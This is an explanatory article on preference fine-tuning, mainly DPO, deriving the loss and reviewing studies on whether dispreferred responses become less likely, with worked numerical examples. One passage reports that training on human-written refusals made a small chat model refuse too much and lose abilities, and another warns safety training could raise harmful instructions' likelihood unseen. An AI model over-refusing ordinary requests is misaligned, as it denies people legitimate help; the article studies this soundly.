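# Does preference-based fine-tuning make dispreferred responses less likely?

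## Preference pairs, response likelihoods and the DPO loss

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response is better, and adjust the model to favour it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the safety training of a small chat model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. The prompt is "How do I create a harmful computer virus?" The preferred response is a refusal, and the dispreferred response is whatever the model answered before this stage. If that answer contained working instructions, the question is whether training on thousands of such pairs makes it less likely than it was before.

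Preference-based fine-tuning usually makes dispreferred responses less likely, but the common training losses do not guarantee this because they depend only on the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a run on a dataset of summaries in which the gap widened while both responses became more likely.

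### How a model gives a response a probability

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, using the prompt and the tokens that came before. (The Bilibili model has a vocabulary of 65,029 tokens.) A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

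$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities at each position therefore sum to one, and no token can gain probability unless others lose it.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

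$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $\pi$ the model. Log-probabilities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

Suppose only three tokens could open a response: "I" with a score of 2, "Sure" with 1 and "First" with 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "I" has probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. If "cannot" has probability 0.5 after "I", and "help" has probability 0.8 after "I cannot", then the three-token response "I cannot help" has probability 0.665 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.266. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, −0.408 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.324 nats.

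Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so their log-likelihoods are low. At a typical probability of 0.3 per token, a 200-token response has a log-likelihood of −241 nats, which is a probability of about $10^{-105}$, and a 400-token response has a log-likelihood of −482 nats. These low values mostly reflect length, since a 20-token response would come to only −24 nats. Even a good answer has a low probability in any particular wording, because it could be worded in an immense number of ways.

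Small changes add up in the same way. If each of 200 tokens drops from a probability of 0.30 to 0.285, the response loses about 10.3 nats and becomes some 28,500 times less likely. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the standard preference-training method masks none of the tokens inside a response, so the words that a refusal and a harmful answer share enter the calculation along with the words that differ.

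### From imitation to preference pairs

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect good responses and train the model to make them more likely. The Bilibili team used fewer than 100,000 examples for this, selected from more than ten million. SFT is limited for both safety and open-ended tasks because it provides examples to imitate but none to avoid, and a request such as "write a poem" has no single right response to imitate. Preference pairs address this limitation, and the same team built over 100,000 of them for writing, instruction following and safety.

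The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. After SFT, they trained a separate reward model on human comparisons to give higher scores to responses that people preferred. They then scored the language model's responses with the reward model and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring responses more frequent. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But the procedure takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can train on the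 pairs directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their loss, DPO, is now the standard example of a loss for training directly on preference pairs.

The source of the responses in a pair affects how likely they are under the model. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, distinguish on-policy pairs, for which developers sample both responses from the model being trained and have people or another model label them, from off-policy pairs, which come from a fixed outside dataset. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model.) For their safety experiments, they sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and had a judge model mark whether each was a refusal. Because on-policy responses are sampled from the model, it was reasonably likely to produce them, whereas an off-policy response may be good and still have a very low likelihood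 under the model.

Li and colleagues encountered this difference when they first used refusals from a human-written collection as the preferred responses and the model's own answers as the dispreferred ones. These refusals had high perplexity, meaning a low average log-likelihood per token, and training towards them made the model refuse too much and lose other abilities. The team then used a system prompt instruction to make the model generate its own refusals, and reported that training on those avoided both problems. These pairs are only loosely on-policy, because the model generated the refusals under an instruction that is absent in training.

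### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends on the difference:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. RLHF fits its reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the pairs.

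The reinforcement learning step then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\rm ref}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x))$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, $\pi$ would maximize the objective by putting all probability on the highest-scoring response, even if that response scored highest because of a flaw in the reward model.

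This problem has an exact solution. Write the KL term out and gather everything under one average, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives

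$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. The trick in *Direct Preference Optimization* is to turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

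$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

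$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The cancellation makes DPO practical, but it also removes $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the loss. At the optimum, a response is more likely than it was under the reference model exactly when its reward exceeds this term, and less likely when its reward is below it. An invented prompt with only three possible responses illustrates this.

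| Response | Reward | Probability in reference model | At the optimum, β = 1 | At the optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 2 | 0.200 | 0.659 | 0.118 + 0.757 = 0.875 |
| Curt refusal | 1 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.118 |
| Harmful answer | −1 | 0.600 | 0.098 | 0.007 |

In the last column, the polite refusal's 0.875 is written as the curt refusal's 0.118 plus a lead of 0.757. Suppose a rater prefers the polite refusal to the curt one. With β at 1, the curt refusal still becomes more likely than before, because it takes over part of the probability that the harmful answer loses. With β at 0.5, it becomes less likely. Its reward of 1 is above the threshold $\beta \log Z(x)$ when β is 1 (0.81) but below it when β is 0.5 (1.26). Comparing the two refusals doesn't reveal this threshold, which depends on all the other responses the model might have given.

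### The reference model, beta and the implicit reward

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, taken at the start of preference training. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x))$ is called the implicit reward of a response because it takes the place of a reward model's score. Dividing it by β gives the change in the response's log-likelihood since preference training began. If β is 0.1, an implicit reward of −2 on a harmful answer means that the answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 20 nats.

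The margin is the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The DPO loss depends on how much the margin has grown relative to the reference model. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this growth the "effective margin", but "margin gain" is a plainer name. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta \times \text{margin gain})$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the difference in implicit rewards as a prediction of which response raters will prefer. A positive value means the first response is predicted to win, and zero means a tie. The model and reference are identical at the start of training, so every pair is a tie, even where the model already refuses far more readily than it complies.

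The Bilibili team sets β to 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper. At this value, the loss on a pair starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.313 when the margin has grown by 10 nats and to 0.049 at 30 nats. The pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks, to about a tenth of its starting value at 30 nats, so training concentrates on pairs that the model does not yet separate well. With a larger β, the loss falls this far at a smaller margin. At 0.5, a gain of 6 nats has the same effect on the loss as 30 nats at 0.1. This is how β keeps the model near the reference. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain this role of β for the RLHF objective in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, where higher values give the model more incentive to stay close to the reference.

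In practice, DPO training often lowers the likelihoods of both the preferred and the dispreferred response. *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by Rafailov and colleagues, calls it a "surface level interpretation" to read the loss as raising the first likelihood and lowering the second.

### Gradients and inner products

Training changes likelihoods only indirectly, by updating the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The gradient of a response's log-likelihood lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that parameter increases.

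If a model has just two parameters, each setting of them can be pictured as a point on a flat map, with one parameter running east and the other north. The height of the ground at that point is the log-likelihood of the preferred response. The gradient is an arrow on the map that points in the steepest uphill direction, and its length, the gradient norm, is greater where the slope is steeper. The log-likelihood of the dispreferred response forms a second landscape over the same map, with its own gradient.

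The inner product of two arrows measures how closely they align, and it equals the product of their eastward parts plus the product of their northward parts. Suppose the preferred response's arrow is (2, 1), two units east and one north, and the dispreferred response's arrow is (1, 2). Their inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The preferred arrow's inner product with itself, its squared norm, is 5. If SFT on the preferred response moves the model a hundredth of the way along that response's arrow, the preferred response's log-likelihood rises by about 0.05 nats. The dispreferred response's log-likelihood also rises, by about 0.04 nats, even though the model was trained only on the preferred response.

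If the second arrow is (−1, 2) instead, the inner product is zero and the same step leaves the log-likelihood of the dispreferred response unchanged. If it is (−2, 1), the inner product is −3 and the step lowers that log-likelihood by about 0.03 nats. The same arithmetic applies to a model with eight billion parameters if the steps are small, except that each arrow then has eight billion entries.

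## What the loss requires and what training runs show

A model that reached the exact optimum $\pi^*$ would still make some dispreferred responses more likely than before fine-tuning. As with the curt refusal earlier, a response becomes less likely at the optimum only if its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$, whether or not it was preferred.

### The threshold at the optimum

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses sampled from the reference model. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ converts this average back into a reward, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is a soft average that gives extra weight to high rewards. It lies between the plain average reward and the highest reward, near the plain average when $\beta$ is large and near the highest reward when $\beta$ is small.

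Suppose a model replies to a factual question in three ways. It gives the correct answer with an explanation 10% of the time (reward 2), the bare answer 10% of the time (reward 1), and a vague reply 80% of the time (reward 0). With β at 1, the new weights are 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739, 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.272 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 1.811, gives probabilities of 0.41 for the explained answer, 0.15 for the bare answer and 0.44 for the vague reply.

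The bare answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, although raters tend to prefer the explained answer. A response becomes more likely if its reward is above log 1.811, or 0.59, and the bare answer's reward is 1. Most of the model's responses before fine-tuning were worse than the bare answer.

But the bare answer becomes less likely when β is below 0.48, the value at which the threshold reaches 1. When β is 0.1, the threshold is 1.77 and the bare answer ends up with a probability of about 0.00005.

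The quality of the usual reply matters just as much. The table below varies only the reward of the usual reply, keeping β at 1 and the rewards of the two answers fixed.

| Reward of usual reply | Threshold | Explained answer (was 0.100) | Bare answer (was 0.100) | Usual reply (was 0.800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.408 | 0.150 | 0.442 |
| 1.5 | 1.53 | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.941 |

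In each case, the explained answer ends up 2.72 times as likely as the bare one, so the margin grows by exactly 1 nat. But both answers become more likely when the usual reply is poor, and both become less likely when it is excellent. When the usual reply is somewhere in between, the explained answer becomes more likely and the bare one less likely.

A drop in the preferred response's probability is therefore not always a fault. If developers sample two mediocre responses from a model that usually does better, the optimum lowers the probability of both. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ideal outcome is unclear for pairs sampled from a model still in training. They are concerned with unsafe dispreferred responses, which should become less likely, and with preferred responses good enough to imitate, such as human demonstrations or a stronger model's output, which should not.

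### What a single pair fixes

The DPO loss for the explained and bare answers is the same in every row of the table, because the loss depends only on the margin gain. A margin can grow in three ways:

- both responses become more likely, and the preferred one gains more nats;
- both become less likely, and the dispreferred one loses more nats;
- the preferred one becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

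Yuan and colleagues list the same three outcomes for a single DPO training step, where the gradients of the two responses decide between them.

What the pair does fix, at the optimum, is the size of the margin gain. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express it through α, the proportion of raters who prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^- \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

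The ideal margin gain, in nats, is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. If 73% of raters prefer the explained answer, the gain is 1 nat when β is 1 and 10 nats when β is 0.1. If 90% prefer it, the gain is 22 nats when β is 0.1. The formula determines the ratio of the two likelihoods but not the likelihood of either answer.

Real datasets rarely include α. Most record only one rater's choice or the majority's, and DPO training treats that choice as unanimous, which amounts to setting α to 1. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one recorded vote with true unanimity, since a proper estimate of α needs more raters. When α is 1, the ideal margin gain is infinite and the loss on the pair has no minimum. The loss approaches zero as the margin widens but never reaches it. On a fixed set of pairs that the model can separate, more training therefore keeps widening the margins.

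### How far the preferred response can rise

If margins kept growing for long enough, the dispreferred response would have to fall eventually, because the preferred one would run out of room. Write $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ for the changes in the two log-likelihoods since the reference model, and $G = \Delta^+ - \Delta^-$ for the margin gain. No probability can exceed one, so no log-likelihood can exceed zero, and the most that the preferred response can gain is the distance from its starting point up to zero:

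$$\Delta^+ \le -\log \pi_{\rm ref}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Substituting $\Delta^+ = G + \Delta^-$ and rearranging gives a ceiling on the dispreferred response's change:

$$\Delta^- \le -\log \pi_{\rm ref}(y^+ \mid x) - G$$

The ceiling is negative, and a fall unavoidable, once the margin gain exceeds $-\log \pi_{\rm ref}(y^+ \mid x)$.

For very short responses, lowering the loss requires the dispreferred response to become less likely almost at once. Suppose the preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is "No", with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and the dispreferred answer is "Yes", with probability 0.3. The probability of "No" can at most double, a gain of 0.69 nats. If the margin between the two log-probabilities grows by 1 nat, "Yes" must therefore fall by at least 0.31 nats, to 0.22 or less. The actual ceiling is 0.18, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than one. At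 β = 0.1, "Yes" has to become less likely by the time the loss has fallen from 0.693 to just 0.659.

The limit barely constrains long responses. A 200-token preferred response with a probability of 0.3 per token starts at a log-probability of −241 nats, so the margin could grow by 241 nats without any change in the dispreferred response's probability. With β at 0.1, the loss at that margin would be about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. The ideal solution would require so large a gain only if all but one in roughly 30 billion raters agreed.

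A preference loss nearly guarantees that a dispreferred one-word answer becomes less likely, but it gives almost no such guarantee for a dispreferred paragraph. Only measurement can show whether the paragraph becomes less likely anyway.

### GPT-2 Medium over a thousand epochs

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses through a very long DPO run. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human judgements about which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. The figures are average log-likelihoods of whole responses, in nats.

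| Measure | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Dispreferred responses | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Margin | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

From epoch 1 to epoch 1000, the log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell by 178.0 nats and that of the preferred ones fell by 61.1, so the margin grew by 116.9 nats. Because the table starts at epoch 1 and not at the reference model, these figures leave out any change during the first pass through the data.

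The limit on how far the preferred responses could rise did not cause the dispreferred ones to fall. The preferred responses began at an average log-probability of −247.2 nats, so they could have supplied the whole gain of 116.9 by rising to −130.3 while the dispreferred ones stayed at −258.9. Even after a thousand passes over the same 100 pairs, the gain was less than half of the available room. Yet the dispreferred responses fell a long way, and the preferred ones fell too.

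Up to epoch 100, the dispreferred responses lost about 2.3 times as many nats as the preferred ones (75.6 against 33.3). Over the remaining 900 epochs, they lost about 3.7 times as many (102.4 against 27.8).

These are averages, and training increasingly concentrates on the pairs that are hard for the model to separate. In a separate run on 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato added up the weight each pair had received. In GPT-2 Medium, the top tenth of pairs held 11% of the total at epoch 1, a nearly even spread, and 44% by epoch 1000. In the much larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth held 52% after only three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4. The dispreferred response could therefore have moved much less in some pairs than the average fall of 178 nats.

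Few developers would train for a thousand epochs on 100 examples. The run shows what happens when the margin gets very large, but evidence about ordinary practice has to come from shorter runs on bigger models.

### One epoch on summaries

Yuan and colleagues ran DPO for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, with β at 0.1, and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. They measured log-likelihoods on evaluation pairs outside the training set, so this tests whether the effect carries over to new examples.

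The log-likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses both tended to fall, and that of the dispreferred response fell further. The two rose and fell together from step to step while the gap between them widened. The DPO measurements were repeated with other models, including Gemma2-9B and Llama3.2-3B, and on the UltraFeedback dataset.

Yuan and colleagues also used TL;DR for their run in which both responses became more likely. Both log-likelihoods tended to rise on the evaluation pairs, most clearly towards the end of training, and the margin still grew. They present this run as an example of what margin-based losses allow in general, but the DPO curves they compare with other losses mostly fall. Among those other losses, the ones that add a term for the preferred response make it easier for that response to become more likely.

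One such run is enough to show that preference-based fine-tuning can make dispreferred responses more likely. A developer who watched only the loss, or only the margin, could not tell that run from one in which the dispreferred summaries became less likely. This hardly matters for summaries, since the dispreferred one is usually only slightly worse. But if the dispreferred responses were instructions for making a weapon, safety training could make those instructions more likely while producing the same curves.

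### A preferred response that rises and then falls

The likelihood of a response can also change direction within a run. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked a set of probe examples while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, with DPO. The dispreferred responses became less likely throughout. The preferred responses slowly became more likely at first and then declined, so both were falling by the end. If the run had been stopped early, DPO would have appeared to work as intended.

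In another experiment, Jian and colleagues asked the same model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used five of the most likely correct responses as the preferred set and five incorrect ones as the dispreferred set. This time, DPO raised the average log-likelihood of the correct responses and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the likelihood of the model's most likely response, which they had left out of both sets.

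The paper also gives reason to be cautious about relying on the margin. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the Qwen model scored 36.3% before any training, 44.3% after SFT, and 35.4% after ordinary DPO was added. LLaMA-3.2-1B's score fell only slightly with DPO, from 50.5% to 49.6%. Combining DPO with a constraint that keeps the SFT loss low and a penalty on the gradients raised the scores to 49.3% for Qwen and 54.4% for LLaMA. These results fit the idea that plain DPO had been making good solutions less likely, although accuracy scores alone can't prove it.

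Jian and colleagues state that a DPO step always changes the preferred response's probability by at least as much as the dispreferred response's, counting increases as positive. This claim is too strong, and their proof reverses an inequality whenever the gradients of the two responses have a positive inner product. A small enough DPO step widens the difference between the responses' log-probabilities, but the difference between their probabilities can still shrink. Suppose the preferred response has probability 0.5 and loses 0.1 nats of log-probability, while the dispreferred one has probability 0.01 and loses a full nat. The log-probability margin grows by 0.9 nats, but the preferred response's probability falls by 0.048 and the dispreferred one's by only 0.006. For short answers, where probabilities of this size occur, a model can give the good answer noticeably less often and still improve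 its loss.

### The drop in dispreferred responses

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Chinese company Baichuan AI and two universities, provides the most systematic before-and-after figures. Its title refers to three effects it attributes to DPO: a drastic drop in the likelihood of dispreferred responses, a degradation of training into mere suppression of those responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the pairs.

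They first looked for these effects in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred and four dispreferred, each starting at a probability of 0.12, and the other two never appeared in the data. Over 2,000 epochs, the probabilities of the preferred responses rose and then declined. Those of the dispreferred responses fell by tens of orders of magnitude, while those of the two responses outside the data rose. They say the toy network exaggerates effects that are milder in real models, partly because it trains repeatedly on the same few examples.

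For the real test, they trained Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B on 5,826 pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems, for one epoch with β at 0.1. They varied the source of the solutions. The preferred solutions were either samples from Baichuan2-33B or the worked solutions supplied with the problems, and the dispreferred ones came from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker Qwen model. The figures below are average log-likelihoods per token, so small differences add up over a long solution.

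| Source of preferred | Source of dispreferred | Model | Preferred, before → after | Dispreferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 13B | −0.918 → −0.968 | −0.939 → −0.998 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 33B | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| Supplied | Baichuan | 13B | −1.678 → −1.627 | −0.924 → −1.229 |
| Supplied | Baichuan | 33B | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
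| Baichuan | Qwen | 13B | −0.946 → −0.879 | −1.711 → −1.885 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 33B | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| Supplied | Qwen | 13B | −1.747 → −1.662 | −1.711 → −1.827 |
| Supplied | Qwen | 33B | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

The dispreferred solutions became less likely in all eight runs. The preferred ones became more likely in six runs and less likely in the two where both solutions came from Baichuan. These results are more favorable to DPO than the GPT-2 and TL;DR results, because most runs had the textbook outcome.

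The drop in the dispreferred solutions' log-probability varied widely. When Baichuan2-33B trained on pairs of Baichuan solutions, it was 0.0036 nats per token. Over a 300-token solution that is about 1.1 nats, which leaves the solution about a third as likely as before. When the dispreferred solutions came from Qwen and the preferred ones from Baichuan, the drop for the same model was 0.31 nats per token, or about 94 nats over 300 tokens.

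"Drastic drop" thus fits only some of the runs, though the dispreferred solutions moved further than the preferred ones in seven of the eight. The exception is Baichuan2-33B with supplied solutions as preferred and its own as dispreferred. In that run, the preferred solutions gained 0.158 nats per token, about twice what the dispreferred ones lost.

Yan and colleagues' explanation for the drop is less convincing than their measurements. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the derivative for the dispreferred response is $-\pi^+/\pi^-$ times the derivative for the preferred one, where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. If these are 0.5 and 0.005, the loss is a hundred times as sensitive to the dispreferred response. This imbalance grows as the dispreferred response gets rarer, so they conclude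 that the fall accelerates while the preferred response gets less and less guidance.

But the hundredfold difference comes from measuring changes in absolute probability. Making the preferred response 1% more likely means adding 0.005 to its probability, and making the dispreferred response 1% less likely means subtracting 0.00005. Both changes lower the loss by the same amount. With respect to log-likelihoods, the two derivatives are always equal and opposite:

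$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}}{\partial \log \pi^+} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta G), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}}{\partial \log \pi^-} = +\beta\, \sigma(-\beta G)$$

The loss's pressure on the two responses also weakens together as the margin gain $G$ increases. *3D-Properties* supports this in its appendix, which reports that token-level gradients are similar in size for the two responses. Since the loss presses equally on both, the usually larger movement of dispreferred responses must come from how the network's shared parameters turn that pressure into changes in probability.

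### Less likely than before, but still the likelier response

A dispreferred response can become much less likely and still be more likely than the one raters preferred. One of the eight Baichuan runs used DPO to train Baichuan2-33B, with supplied solutions as the preferred responses and the model's own faulty solutions as the dispreferred ones. Training made the supplied solutions more likely and the faulty ones less likely, but only narrowed the gap between them from 1.08 to 0.85 nats per token. The faulty solutions still had the higher log-probability, at −0.425 nats per token against −1.273 for the supplied ones.

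Chen and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in 2024. They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. DPO software usually reports a different accuracy, the share of pairs whose margin is larger than it was under the reference model. That test is easier to pass, since the margin can grow while the model still gives the dispreferred response the higher likelihood.

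Most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, all now old. They also used the ratio formula above to calculate what a perfectly trained model would score on a dataset with several raters per pair. Zephyr ranked 42% of the pairs in that dataset correctly, compared with 99% for a perfectly trained model (the median over a range of values for β).

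Length explains part of this low score. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and at a probability of 0.3 per token, 100 extra tokens lower a response's log-likelihood by 120 nats. Comparing log-likelihoods per token corrects for this and raises Zephyr's score to 54%, which is still barely better than guessing and far below the corresponding ideal of 98%. So length explains why the score was below one half, but not why it was so far from the ideal.

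The rest of the explanation lies in the reference model. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the dispreferred response leads at the start. To reverse the order, the margin has to grow by $c$, and Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the loss on the pair has fallen to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

or below. With β at 0.1, a lead of 50 nats requires a loss of 0.007, about a hundredth of its starting value.

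In one example pair, the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −250 nats to the preferred response and −220 to the dispreferred one. Training lowers these to −255 and −245, which increases the margin by 20 nats and cuts the loss by 82%, from 0.693 to 0.127. The dispreferred response is now $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times less likely than it was, but its log-probability is still 10 nats higher than the preferred response's, so it is about 22,000 times as likely.

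The loss does not prioritize pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly, because every pair starts with the same loss and the same weight, even one ranked incorrectly by 100 nats. If training then adds 10 or 20 nats to most margins, the pairs with a small initial error become correctly ranked and the rest keep their original order.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, on HH-RLHF for five epochs. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to climb, when the model was overfitting. They also trained GPT-2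 and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each model and the same dataset throughout. The hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones, as one would expect if leads add up token by token.

How much a wrong ranking matters also depends on the length of the responses. The model will never produce either of the responses at −255 and −245 nats word for word, so their order is a poor guide to its output. With short answers, the order determines which one users see more often. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a dangerous request with probability 0.90 and "No" with probability 0.05, and raters prefer "No". If training raises the margin by 2 nats and leaves the remaining 0.05 unchanged, the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.67 and that of "No" rises to 0.28. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, but the model still gives the dispreferred answer about two times out of three.

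Training until the model ranks every pair correctly may make its answers worse. During the Pythia training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 500 prompts with a baseline's. They used these judgments to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons the model won. Early on, ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

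## How one gradient step moves both responses

The probabilities of both responses depend on the same parameters, so a training step that changes one also changes the other. Their gradients determine how much each probability changes and in which direction.

### The DPO gradient

Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-likelihoods. The loss's derivatives with respect to these log-likelihoods are equal and opposite, as shown earlier, so with $G$ again standing for the margin gain, the chain rule gives

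$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta G)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta w\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta G)$$

On the two-parameter map from earlier, the step's direction is the preferred response's arrow minus the dispreferred response's arrow. If the arrows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), that direction is (1, −1), or south-east.

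The weight $w$ starts at half of β and shrinks as the margin widens. It is always positive and multiplies the whole step, so it affects how far the responses move but not in which direction. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same step for a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. In that model, the step is proportional to the difference between the two responses' features, so a feature that both have to the same degree has no effect on it.

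For a small step, a log-likelihood changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step. This first-order approximation gives the changes in the two log-likelihoods, $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$:

$$\delta^+ \approx \eta w\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\right), \qquad \delta^- \approx \eta w\left(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

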